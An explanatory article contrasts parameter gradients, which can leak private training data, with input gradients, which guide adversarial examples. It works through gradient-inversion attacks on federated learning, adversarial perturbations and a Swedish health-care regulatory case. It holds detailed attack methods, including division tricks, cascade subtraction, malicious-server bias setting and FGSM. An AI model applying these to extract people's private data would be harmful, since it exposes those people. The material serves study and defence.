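# Why hiding input gradients and hiding parameter gradients are different defences

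## Two gradients from one backward pass

Training a neural network can yield two gradients of the same error, and an attacker wants each for a different reason. The parameter gradient, used to adjust the model, contains the training data in scaled form, so hiding it can keep that data private. The input gradient shows how to change an input so that the model makes a mistake. Hiding it makes this weakness harder to find but doesn't remove it.

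A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called parameters. It turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a label for what the photograph shows. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to bring the outputs closer to the right answers. This requires a gradient, which is a list of derivatives with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the model's error grows as that parameter grows. The standard algorithm for computing the gradient is back-propagation. *How the backpropagation algorithm works*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, dates the algorithm to the 1970s and its wide recognition to a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams.

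Two kinds of attack use gradients computed by back-propagation. In gradient inversion, an attacker who observes a parameter gradient uses it to reconstruct the private data that produced it. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, within a set limit, to make the model err. The attacker usually chooses the alteration using the input gradient. Researchers speak of gradients "leaking" in both cases, which can cause confusion. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber, 2023) distinguishes the two, stating that the gradient with respect to the parameters can reveal training samples, whereas the gradient with respect to the input "only ever directs the perturbation applied to an input".

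### Layers, loss and the chain rule

The simplest networks are chains of layers. A layer takes a list of numbers a and computes a new list z:

z = Wa + b

W is a table of numbers called weights, with one row for each entry of z and one column for each entry of a. The weight in row j and column k multiplies the k-th entry of a, and the product is added into the j-th entry of z. Each position in z is called a neuron. The list b holds one constant per neuron, called a bias, which shifts that neuron's result up or down. The layer then applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to each entry of z separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The layer's outputs, called activations, are the list a for the next layer. For the first layer, a is the input x.

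The chain ends with the loss L, a single number that measures how far the output y is from the target t. The examples here use half the squared error, L = ½(y − t)². The half is there only to cancel the 2 that appears when one differentiates the square, as Alasmary (2026) notes in *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm*. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy instead, but nothing below depends on the choice of loss.

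The remaining tool is the chain rule. Suppose a small increase in u raises v by three times as much, and a small increase in v lowers the loss by twice as much. Then a small increase in u lowers the loss by six times as much. Rates multiply along a route, and if u affects the loss by several routes, their contributions add up.

### Deriving both gradients

Back-propagation begins with a forward pass, which computes and stores every z and every a from the input to the loss. The backward pass then runs from the loss towards the input. At each layer it computes the local error δ, the derivative of the loss with respect to z. For neuron j, δⱼ is the rate at which the loss changes with zⱼ when the other z values in that layer are held fixed.

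With δ in hand, the parameter gradient takes two short steps. The weight Wⱼₖ affects the loss only through zⱼ, and zⱼ moves by aₖ for each unit of Wⱼₖ, so the derivative for that weight is δⱼaₖ. The bias bⱼ moves zⱼ one for one, so its derivative is δⱼ itself. For a whole layer:

dL/dW = δaᵀ  and  dL/db = δ

The raised T marks a transpose, which swaps the rows and columns of a table and so turns a column into a row. The product δaᵀ, called an outer product, is a table of the same shape as W. Its j-th row is the list a multiplied by the number δⱼ.

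The algorithm finds δ for an earlier layer by carrying it back through the weights. An activation aₖ feeds every neuron of the layer above it, changing zⱼ by Wⱼₖ per unit. Summing the effects on L through all of these neurons gives dL/da = Wᵀδ. Multiplying each entry by the slope of the activation function at that neuron gives the δ of the layer below, and the procedure repeats. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, attribute the algorithm's efficiency to reusing the errors of the layer above and numbers already computed in the forward pass to find each layer's errors.

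At the first layer the list a is the input x, and no activation function lies beneath it. One last multiplication by the weights therefore gives the input gradient. Writing W₁ and δ₁ for the first layer's weights and local error:

dL/dW₁ = δ₁xᵀ

dL/dx = W₁ᵀδ₁

Both formulas use the same δ₁. The parameter gradient multiplies it by the input x, while the input gradient multiplies it by the weights and depends on x only through δ₁.

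The two gradients also differ in size. Alasmary's running example is a small network with three inputs, hidden layers of five and four neurons, and three outputs. Its parameter gradient has 59 entries (47 weights and 12 biases), and its input gradient has three.

At each layer, the backward pass computes the gradient for that layer's parameters and passes the error back towards the input. Ordinary training doesn't need the input gradient, so it stops before computing it. *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient* (2015), a paper on training with altered inputs, points out that one more step, from the first hidden layer to the input, would produce it. *Accelerating Adversarial Perturbation by 50% with Semi-backward Propagation* (2022) observes that someone crafting an adversarial example needs only the input gradient, and saves computation by skipping the parameter gradients.

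A single backward pass can compute both gradients. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this to speed up adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples in order to resist them. The usual method runs several extra passes per step to craft the examples, and it took 5,418 minutes on the image collection CIFAR-10. The faster method crafts them using the input gradient from the same backward pass that supplies the parameter gradient. It took 785 minutes, against 780 for ordinary training, and the resulting model was about as robust as the one from the usual method.

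### A worked example

The example network has two inputs, one hidden layer of two ReLU neurons, and one output. All biases are zero. The input is x = (1, 2) and the target is 1. The rows of the hidden layer's weight matrix W₁ are (1, 0.5) and (−1, 1), and the output weights are (0.5, −1).

On the forward pass, the first hidden neuron gets 1·1 + 0.5·2 = 2 and the second gets −1·1 + 1·2 = 1. Both are positive, so ReLU passes them on unchanged. The output is 0.5·2 − 1·1 = 0. The target is 1, so the loss is ½(0 − 1)² = 0.5.

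On the backward pass, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is y − t = −1. Multiplying it by the output weights gives −1 · (0.5, −1) = (−0.5, 1). ReLU has slope 1 at positive values, so this is also the hidden layer's local error, δ₁ = (−0.5, 1). The remaining gradients are found by multiplying δ₁ by values already known.

- The bias gradient is δ₁ itself, (−0.5, 1).
- The weight gradient δ₁xᵀ has the rows −0.5 · (1, 2) = (−0.5, −1) and 1 · (1, 2) = (1, 2).
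- The input gradient W₁ᵀδ₁ has the entries 1·(−0.5) + (−1)·1 = −1.5 and 0.5·(−0.5) + 1·1 = 0.75.

Raising x₁ from 1 to 1.1 moves the output to 0.15 and lowers the loss from 0.5 to about 0.36. The loss therefore changes at a rate of about −1.4, close to the −1.5 that the input gradient predicts, and the two differ because the loss curves. An attacker who wanted a larger loss would lower x₁ and raise x₂.

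### What an observer can recover

Suppose an observer sees only the hidden layer's parameter gradient. Dividing the first row of the weight gradient by the first bias gradient gives (−0.5, −1) / −0.5 = (1, 2), and the second row gives (1, 2) / 1 = (1, 2). Either row recovers the private input exactly, without the weights or the target. This works because row j of the weight gradient is δⱼx and the matching bias gradient is δⱼ, so dividing cancels δⱼ and leaves x.

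The division fails only where δⱼ is zero, and a single nonzero δⱼ is enough to recover the input. With the input (2, 1), the second hidden neuron gets −1 and ReLU switches it off, so its row of the gradient is all zeros. The first neuron is still on, and dividing its row, (0.25, 0.125), by its bias gradient, 0.125, gives (2, 1). The whole gradient vanishes only if every neuron is off or the output is exactly right. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved in *Inverting Gradients* that the input to a layer where every input feeds every neuron can be recovered from the gradient whatever the rest of the network looks like, provided that some entry of the loss's derivative at that layer is not zero. Recent attacks still use this ratio as their basic step. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) extends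 it to gradients averaged over whole batches of images.

Suppose the observer has the input gradient (−1.5, 0.75), all the weights and the target. While both hidden neurons are on, the example network simplifies to y = 1.5x₁ − 0.75x₂, and its input gradient is (y − 1) · (1.5, −0.75). Matching this to the observed values gives y = 0, but that doesn't identify the input. Every point on the line x₂ = 2x₁ with x₁ positive has both neurons on and an output of 0, so (1, 2), (3, 6) and (0.01, 0.02) all have exactly the same input gradient. Their weight gradients differ, and for (3, 6) the rows are (−1.5, −3) and (3, 6).

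The observer has learned one equation that ties x₁ to x₂. She can also rule out the cases where only one neuron is on, since the input gradient would then be a multiple of that neuron's row of weights, and it is a multiple of neither row. How much an input gradient reveals depends on the network. Many ReLU neurons would cut the possible inputs into smaller regions, and a smooth activation function, whose slope varies with z, would make the gradient change along the line. In those cases an observer with the weights could narrow x down further, but she would have to solve a system of equations. No row of the input gradient is a multiple of x, so she could not recover x with a single division.

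Anyone who holds the weights can compute the input gradient from the parameter gradient by multiplying the bias gradient by W₁ᵀ. Here, W₁ᵀ · (−0.5, 1) = (−1.5, 0.75). The same observer can recover only part of the parameter gradient from the input gradient. W₁ has an inverse in this example, so they can solve for the bias gradient, δ₁, but they can't compute the weight gradient without x.

Attackers use this relation to recover training data. *R-CONV* (2024) reconstructs images from the parameter gradients of convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters of weights across the picture. It first computes the input gradient of the last, fully connected layer from that layer's weight gradient, bias gradient and parameters. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) does the same, then carries the result back through the earlier layers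 to recover the training example. Both attacks compute an input gradient from parameter gradients as an intermediate step towards the data.

### Who can see which gradient

Security researchers classify attackers by their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's weights and can run the backward pass, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Who can get which gradient depends mostly on the kind of access a system gives, and three common arrangements differ considerably in this respect.

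In a prediction service, a company keeps its model on its own servers and answers queries over the internet. The user has black-box access and sees neither gradient. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) describe keeping the model closed as the quick solution that most companies adopt. They judge black-box attacks much weaker than white-box ones but much more realistic, because so many applications use models through black-box access. The parameter gradients from training stayed inside the company, which already had the training data. Answering a query doesn't require a parameter gradient, and the company sees the query in plain form, so it has nothing to reconstruct.

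**A downloaded model.** When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone has white-box access. Anyone who downloads them can compute the input gradient W₁ᵀδ₁ at any input, and no software setting can prevent this, because the calculation needs only the weights and the chosen input. They can also compute parameter gradients, but only on data they already have. To compute the parameter gradient that would expose somebody else's photograph, they would need the photograph itself.

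Federated learning shares the parameter gradient with someone other than the person whose data produced it. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method, developed at Google, for data such as the text people type on their phones, which is useful for training but too sensitive to collect. A central server sends the current model to selected devices, called clients. Each client computes an update on its own data and returns only the update, and the server combines the updates into a new model for the next round. In the simplest version, FedSGD, the update is the parameter gradient. In federated averaging, each client takes several training steps and returns the changed weights. If each client takes only one step, the two methods send the same information, because the change in the weights is the gradient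 times a step size that the server ordinarily knows.

The method came into wide use. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has used it to train next-word prediction, emoji suggestion and smart replies, and that Apple has used it for speech recognition in Siri. The paper also lists projects by hospitals and banks.

McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and "will generally contain much less". The first claim is a theorem, but the second depends on the circumstances and fails completely in the worked example, where one division returned the whole input. Their footnote describes another case where it fails. Suppose the input has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, with zeros for words the user never typed. Column k of δ₁xᵀ is δ₁ times xₖ, so the columns for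 unused words are all zero, and the remaining columns reveal which words the user typed. This holds even when the client adds up the gradients over everything on the phone.

The server is in a position to exploit this. The usual assumption is an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol and examines what it legitimately receives. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) calls this the assumption behind most deployed federated systems. The server has the weights, because it sent them out, and in the basic protocol it also has each client's parameter gradient, so it lacks only the data.

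Google's arrangement has since changed. Daly and colleagues explain that phones in the older system uploaded gradients, and that Google added protocols to limit what the server could observe in them, because clients could not trust the server. In the new system, phones upload the training data itself, encrypted, and only programs published in advance can decrypt it, inside enclaves (protected areas of a processor that the machine's owner supposedly cannot read). The backward pass now runs on Google's servers, and the people operating them see only the results that the published program releases, not the data or any individual gradient.

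Unlike the server, a client sees other clients' gradients only after they have been combined into the next model. But it receives that model in full, which gives it white-box access. Queyrut and colleagues describe a client who copies the model from the device's memory, computes stickers that make it misread road signs, and puts them up where other people's cars run the same model. Preventing the device from storing input gradients would not help because, as they note, the client can calculate them from the weights and activations.

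## Reading private data out of a parameter gradient

In the worked example, one division recovered the private input because the gradient came from a single example. Clients usually train on batches, which are groups of examples processed together, and send the average of the examples' gradients. To recover one of the examples, the server has to undo the averaging.

### What a batch does to the division

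Each neuron mixes the inputs in the batch in its own proportions. For neuron j, the weight gradient is now the sum of δⱼx over the examples, and the bias gradient is the sum of δⱼ. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives a mixture of the inputs, in which each input's share is its part of the total local error at that neuron. The shares add up to one, and *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) uses this constraint in an attack. Local errors can have either sign, so some shares can be negative and the mixture may not resemble any input in the batch.

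With ReLU, an example that leaves a neuron switched off has a local error of zero there, so it contributes nothing to that neuron's mixture. If only one example in the batch switches the neuron on, the division returns that example exactly.

Both cases occur in the example network when a batch contains the two inputs used before, (1, 2) and (2, 1), each with target 1, and their gradients are added. (Averaging would halve every number and leave the ratios unchanged.) Both inputs switch on the first hidden neuron. Its weight gradient is (−0.5, −1) + (0.25, 0.125) = (−0.25, −0.875), and its bias gradient is −0.5 + 0.125 = −0.375. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives about (0.67, 2.33), which is four thirds of (1, 2) minus one third of (2, 1) and matches neither input. Only (1, 2) switches on the second neuron, so the same division there still gives (1, 2).

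### Subtracting what the attacker already has

An attack that stops here recovers only examples that are each the only one to activate some neuron. Each neuron is on for every input on one side of a flat boundary, so an example surrounded by others can never be the only one on that side. But the attacker also has the model's weights. In the cascade attack of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, the attacker uses them to run each recovered example through a copy of the model, computes the gradient it must have contributed, and subtracts that from the observed gradient. Some of the remaining examples may now be alone in activating a neuron, so the attacker divides again, and repeats this until no neuron isolates a new example.

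In the small batch above, the attacker has (1, 2) and needs that example's target to compute its gradient. The model's output for (1, 2) is 0, so the local error at the second neuron is (0 − t) · (−1) = t. The observed bias gradient there is 1, so the target is 1. Subtracting this example's contribution from the first neuron leaves a weight gradient of (0.25, 0.125) and a bias gradient of 0.125. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (2, 1), the last missing input in the batch.

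Subtracting a false candidate would corrupt everything that remains, so the attacker has to tell real examples from mixtures. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi use the labels to do this. For each possible label, the attacker computes the local error the candidate would have caused and compares it with the observed bias gradient. Only a real example under its true label will match. The test works because there are few labels to try. It would fail in the example network, where the target can be any number and the false candidate (0.67, 2.33) would pass with a target of 0.

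The main tests used a two-layer network with 1,000 ReLU neurons and a passive (honest-but-curious) server. The table gives the average share of a batch that the server recovered from one gradient.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
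| HARUS (smartphone motion data) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The cascade can't start unless some neurons fire rarely. If every neuron fired on a random half of the images, the chance that a given neuron isolated one image out of 100 would be around 10⁻²⁸. But real images have a lot in common, so a neuron whose weights line up with the average image fires on nearly all of them, while one whose weights point the other way fires only on unusual images. The attack recovers these unusual images first. In one batch of 256, it recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images in successive passes before stalling at 61. The early ones were noticeably darker than the rest. An average recovery rate therefore understates the risk to someone whose data is unlike other people's.

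Other passive attacks don't need any example to be alone. *SPEAR* (2024) was the first to exactly reconstruct whole batches under these conditions. A batch's weight gradient is the product of two unknown tables, one holding the local errors and the other the inputs. The gradient can be split into two tables of the right shapes in infinitely many ways, but ReLU makes the right split identifiable. With random starting weights, about half of the true local errors are exactly zero, and a wrong split has far fewer zeros. For a batch of b examples, the attack draws random sets of b − 1 neurons until it finds a set in which some example's local errors are all zero. The chance of this for a given example is 1 in 2ᵇ⁻¹, so the search time grows exponentially with b, and in practice the attack reaches batches of about 25.

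*SPEAR++* (2025) replaces the random draws with an optimisation that searches for splits with many zeros. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 neurons, it recovered every batch of 65, 41% of batches of 100 and none of 150. With 4,000 neurons it recovered every batch of 150, so the batch size it can recover depends heavily on the width of the layer.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi compare their result at a batch size of 128 with the earlier figure of about 65 for the same width. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the earlier tests counted only batches recovered in full and used CIFAR-10, where the cascade recovered two thirds of the images in a batch of 128.

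The cascade also needs a network whose first layer is fully connected and followed by ReLU. SPEAR works on such a layer at any depth, but on a deeper layer it recovers that layer's input, not the original data. Geiping and colleagues point out that image classifiers rarely start with a fully connected layer. The passive tests of the cascade all used random starting weights, so they don't show how well it would work later in training. The cascade also needs the gradient of a single step, and extending it to federated averaging is future work.

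### A server that chooses the weights

A malicious server, also called an active one, can create rarely firing neurons instead of relying on chance. Before sending out the model, it sets the first layer's biases so that each neuron fires for only a few examples. With this change, the cascade recovered 98% of a batch of 300 ImageNet images. When the server also had one batch of similar data to calibrate the biases, it recovered all the motion records in batches of up to 512.

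In *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the server deliberately gives several neurons the same weights but different biases. The neurons' boundaries are therefore parallel and cut the data into slices. The server compares neighbouring neurons to get the combined contribution of the records in one slice. An algebraic test shows whether the slice holds exactly one record, and if it holds more, the server cuts it again in the next round. An earlier attack from the same group kept halving slices down to a preset width, so it could mistake two close records for one.

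The test matters most for tabular data, such as rows of income or medical figures. An attacker can see whether a reconstructed image looks like a photograph, but a wrong row of numbers looks as plausible as a right one. Diana and colleagues argue that this difficulty made tabular data seem safer than it is. Their attack recovers such records exactly, including the value the model was learning to predict.

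Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed and tested the main families of attack in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*. They consider attacks by malicious servers impractical because clients can detect the tampering, but this holds only for clients that check. Diana and colleagues assume that clients apply whatever model they receive, as a phone does unless its software inspects the model first.

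### Gradient matching

If the first layer isn't fully connected, the attacker can instead search for the private input by gradient matching. They make up an input, compute the parameter gradient it would produce, and adjust the input until that gradient resembles the observed one.

Write g(x′) for the parameter gradient at the guess x′, and g* for the gradient the client sent. The simplest measure of the mismatch adds up the squared differences over all parameters:

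D(x′) = ‖g(x′) − g*‖²

To reduce D, the attacker needs its derivative with respect to the guess:

dD/dx′ = 2 (∂g/∂x′)ᵀ (g(x′) − g*)

The gradient g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the parameters. Differentiating it again with respect to the input gives a mixed second derivative, ∂²L/∂W∂x′, the rate at which each entry of the parameter gradient changes as each pixel changes. Software computes its product with a vector by back-propagating through the backward pass.

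The attacker can do all of this alone, because it chooses the guess, already has the model's weights, and holds g* as a fixed list of numbers. The search does use a derivative with respect to an input, but the client never computes it, so the client can withhold only g*.

A model with one weight shows how the search works. Let y = wx, with w = 2, target t = 1 and private input x = 1. The observed gradient is (wx − t)x = (2 − 1) · 1 = 1. Suppose the attacker knows w and t and guesses x′ = 2. This guess gives a gradient of (4 − 1) · 2 = 6, which is 5 too high. The mixed second derivative at the guess is 2wx′ − t = 7, so the squared difference D between the two gradients has derivative dD/dx′ = 2 · 7 · 5 = 70. Subtracting 0.01 times this derivative moves the guess to 1.3, where the gradient is 2.08, and further steps bring the guess to 1.

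If the attacker starts at −1, the same procedure ends at −0.5. The gradient there is (−1 − 1) · (−0.5) = 1, which matches the true gradient exactly even though the input is wrong. An attacker who knows that the input is a pixel brightness between 0 and 1 can rule out −0.5. Such knowledge from outside the gradient is called a prior. If the model had a bias, the bias gradient would also distinguish the two inputs, because it is 1 for the true input and −2 for the false one.

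Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) introduced the method in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. They started from random noise, searched for the image and its label together, and reconstructed small photographs almost perfectly. They also reconstructed sentences from a language model by recovering the lists of numbers that stand for words and then looking up the nearest word to each. Batches were harder, partly because the same images in a different order give the same gradient, so they adjusted one image at a time.

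Their networks were easy to attack. The weights were random. The networks also used sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, instead of ReLU, because the search needed a network that could be differentiated twice. ReLU's slope jumps at zero and is constant on either side.

Geiping and colleagues made the search work on deeper, trained ReLU networks. They minimised this quantity instead:

1 − (g(x′) · g*) / (‖g(x′)‖ ‖g*‖) + α TV(x′)

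The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, whatever their lengths. This part of the objective is called the cosine distance. They chose it because a gradient's length mostly reflects how well the model already handles the example, while its direction carries information about the example's content. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It serves as the prior because natural images are mostly smooth. The term penalises speckled guesses, and α sets how strongly. They also kept every pixel between 0 and 1.

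Whether the new objective did better depended on the network. Geiping and colleagues scored reconstructions by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher means closer to the original. On the small untrained network that Zhu and colleagues had used, the older objective scored 46 and the new one 18. On a trained ResNet, a standard image classifier, the older objective scored 7 and the new one 14. Geiping and colleagues also recovered recognisable ImageNet photographs from a 152-layer ResNet, but the amount that leaked varied by image. Two photographs of fish came out clearly, while one of a black swan revealed almost nothing. Several images were still recoverable from a gradient averaged over 100 images.

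### How well matching works on current image models

In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Viktor Valadi and colleagues tested gradient matching on the kinds of image models developers use now. They gave the attacker every advantage consistent with an honest server: known labels, one training step, target images chosen because they were vulnerable and, in nearly all the tests, a batch size of one.

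They also strengthened the attack by using batch normalisation statistics. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using their mean and variance. Clients often return a running average of these statistics, which by default is nine tenths the old value and one tenth the new. The server sent out the old value, so it can recover the statistics of the client's data exactly by computing ten times the returned average minus nine times the old value. The reconstruction then has to match these statistics as well as the gradient.

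Even so, the attack mostly failed on ImageNet classifiers in their standard configurations. Swin-T, a transformer that processes an image in patches, leaked the most, with a reconstruction that showed coarse structure and colour. The reconstructions from ConvNeXt-T and SwinV2-T showed only faint traces of colour, and those from MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 were close to pure noise. When Valadi and colleagues added a second image to the batch, the Swin-T reconstruction also became noise.

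Valadi and colleagues ran the same kind of test on three object detectors, which find and label things within a picture. The attack failed on all three when the client trained in the ordinary training mode, where batch normalisation computes its statistics from the current input. In inference mode, where batch normalisation uses stored statistics, the attack recovered a faint but visible outline from one detector, YOLOv8-nano. They suggest that computing statistics from the input makes the gradient a more complicated function of that input, which makes the attack's search harder. That can't be the whole explanation, since the attack failed on another detector, RetinaNet, in both modes.

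A search may fail because the gradient does not determine the image, or because the search missed it. To help tell these apart, Valadi and colleagues built a probe that moves in small steps along a straight line from random noise to the true image. At intervals it checks whether the next step lowers the mismatch more than the best of ten random steps of the same length. If a random step usually lowers it more, a search that starts from noise has no guidance towards the true image. The probe needs the true image, so it is useful to auditors but not to attackers. It takes about 4,000 forward and backward passes, roughly a tenth of the computation for a single attack.

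In training mode, a random step won 97% of the time for YOLOv8-nano, 88% for RetinaNet and 91% for DETR. In inference mode, the figure for YOLOv8-nano fell to zero, consistent with the attack's success in that mode. There the mismatch varied by only about 10⁻¹⁰ along the line, and the attack failed until the researchers switched to higher numerical precision, without which the model would have wrongly appeared safe.

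A bad score on the probe is stronger evidence than a good one. The full attack failed on every model with a bad score, but it also failed on ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, adapted for small images, which had good scores. At full ImageNet resolution the probe doesn't work, because the random steps are too weak and every model gets a perfect score. The ImageNet results therefore rest only on failed attacks, with one target image that the researchers had selected using Swin-T.

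### Why some attacks succeed where others fail

The cascade recovers 128 photographs at once while gradient matching struggles with two, mainly because the networks differ. The gradient of a fully connected first layer contains the raw pixels multiplied by one number per neuron, and algebra can reverse that. The models in the feasibility study process the image in patches or with small filters, so the same algebra does not recover the pixels. Small design changes also matter. Swin-T and SwinV2-T became fully reconstructable after Valadi and colleagues adapted their first layers to take small CIFAR-10 images.

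The result also depends on the type of attack. Valadi and colleagues read their failed attacks as evidence that the gradients don't contain enough information. Their tests support only their narrower claim, that the gradients don't expose the input in a form that matching can extract. A search can miss information that is there. On a fully connected network with a batch of 20, SPEAR recovered exact images from gradients that gave Geiping's search only approximate ones. Geiping's theorem also still applies to a batch of one. If a classifier ends in a fully connected layer, its gradient reveals that layer's input exactly, and that input is the network's summary of the image. Valadi and colleagues accept that gradients may leak such information even when the image stays hidden.

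Guo and colleagues tried to prove how matching degrades. Their theorem gives an upper bound on the error that grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of pixels. It assumes that the mismatch is strongly convex (bowl-shaped with a single lowest point). The one-weight model above breaks this assumption because two inputs match its gradient perfectly, so the trend in their experiments is better evidence than the proof.

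A better prior can make up for some of what the gradient lacks. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) describes one version, in which the attacker takes an image generator trained on public pictures and searches over its short input code instead of over pixels. This leaves far fewer possible images, nearly all of them realistic. A realistic result can still mislead, and Guo and colleagues found that such attacks recover the kind of image but not the image itself. Valadi and colleagues tested the extreme case of a good prior by starting their search from the true image plus noise. On the networks that withstood the ordinary attack, the result was no better than the starting point. They don't extend their conclusions to learned priors, and they cite GradViT, a 2022 attack that used a learned prior to reconstruct full-size images from the gradients of vision transformers.

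Federated averaging makes these attacks harder, because the server sees only a client's starting and finishing weights. Guo and colleagues found that this alone gives some protection against matching. Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, reduce that protection by estimating the path between the two sets of weights and averaging the gradient at several points along it. Their reconstructions of small images were closer to the originals than those from the strongest earlier method of this type.

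### Sentences recovered by another client

Text is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so an attacker's guess is either right or wrong, and the attacker can check it. *MineGrad* (2026) reports that a server could almost perfectly reconstruct the texts that clients used to fine-tune a language model, though the quality fell as the texts got longer.

Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, consider a weaker attacker, an ordinary client who sees only the combined model. The client compares two successive versions of the model to get the average gradient, then subtracts its own contribution to get the average over everyone else.

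The model's embedding table holds one row of numbers per token, and its gradient reveals which tokens the others used, as McMahan and colleagues described for typed words. The attacker builds candidate sentences from these tokens, choosing each next token by how well it agrees with the gradient of the model's output layer and how fluent the sentence is according to the model. For each finished candidate, the attacker computes the gradient it would have caused and checks whether that gradient appears in the observed average at the same strength for several different tokens. The attacker then subtracts the gradients of the sentences that pass, as in the cascade, and searches again.

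In one test, four other clients each trained on 32 short film-review sentences. The attacker recovered 100 of the 128 sentences word for word and produced no false ones. The first pass found 51, and seven more passes found the other 49. Earlier attacks recovered no complete sentence in any of the settings tested. One of the strongest of them, DAGER, checks whether a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model, is a weighted sum of the gradient's rows. When the batch has more tokens than the embedding has numbers, almost any token passes this check. The test had 2,048 tokens and embeddings of 768 numbers.

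The attack is fully effective only on parallel-residual language models, and recovery falls towards zero as the combined batch grows. Adding random noise to the shared gradient, even at the lowest level tested, stopped the attack completely. Clipping, which caps the size of a gradient, made no difference.

### The Swedish health-care case

Regulators have had to judge the risk before researchers agreed on it. In autumn 2022 the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) advised two health-care providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, that wanted to use federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The project used no real personal data, according to IMY's Swedish-language slides, *Decentraliserad AI inom hälso- och sjukvården* (2023).

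The legal question was whether exchanging models amounts to disclosing patient data. According to IMY's *English Summary* of March 2023, it would be "possible, albeit cumbersome" for either provider to extract personal data from the other's model. IMY therefore concluded that the exchange would disclose patient data, which is generally secret in Swedish health care. It did not extend this conclusion beyond the project to other forms of federated learning.

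Valadi and colleagues cite the case as an example of the harm that uncertainty about gradient inversion can cause, and report that the project was not extended. In its summary, IMY instead names two related attacks, membership inference, which determines whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a finished model. Valadi and colleagues write that by 2026 Swedish policy had become more favourable, and officials increasingly presented federated learning as a way to share data responsibly if the specific risks are assessed.

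Their study offers little reassurance about a project like this one. It covers image models, but the hospitals planned to train on tables of patient data. On tabular data, a passive server running the cascade recovered every motion record in a batch of 64. But that result came from a single gradient at random starting weights, and the hospitals would have exchanged models after local training. None of these experiments measured how much data would leak under the arrangement that IMY had to judge.

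## Changing a prediction with an input gradient

Someone crafting an adversarial example wants the model to get an input wrong. Unlike the server in a gradient inversion attack, they already have that input and often chose it themselves.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define an adversarial example as an altered input x + η that the model gives a label other than the correct one for x, where the alteration η stays within a limit ε. The limit usually applies to each entry separately, so no pixel value may change by more than ε. On CIFAR-10, researchers mostly set ε to 8/255, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Image files store brightness in 256 levels, so each value may move by up to eight levels, a change people often can't see. For ImageNet the usual limit is 4/255.

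### A single step

The attacker wants the allowed alteration that raises the loss most. For small alterations the loss changes almost linearly:

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

Here g₁ to gₙ are the entries of the input gradient dL/dx. Each product contains only one entry of η, so the attacker can choose the entries one at a time. The product gᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and is as big as the limit allows. The best choice is therefore

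η = ε · sign(dL/dx)

where sign replaces each entry with +1 or −1. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the gradient's entries, ignoring their signs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced this attack as the fast gradient sign method. It needs one forward and one backward pass.

In the example network, the input gradient at (1, 2) is (−1.5, 0.75). With ε = 0.1, the attacker lowers x₁ to 0.9 and raises x₂ to 2.1. The linear estimate of the new loss is 0.5 + 0.1 · (1.5 + 0.75) = 0.725. Running the network on (0.9, 2.1) gives an output of 0.5·1.95 − 1·1.2 = −0.225 and a loss of about 0.75.

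A higher loss can lead to a wrong answer, but it doesn't always. Suppose somebody uses this network to decide yes or no and counts any output above −0.1 as a yes. The original input, with an output of 0, gets a yes, and the altered input gets a no.

To do this, the attacker needed the weights, the input and its target. The attack returned two signs, "lower x₁" and "raise x₂". For a CIFAR-10 image it would return 3,072 signs, one for each of the three colour values of each pixel. The signs give a direction in which to change the input. They contain no private data because, although the input gradient depends on x, the attacker supplied x.

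### Why tiny changes add up

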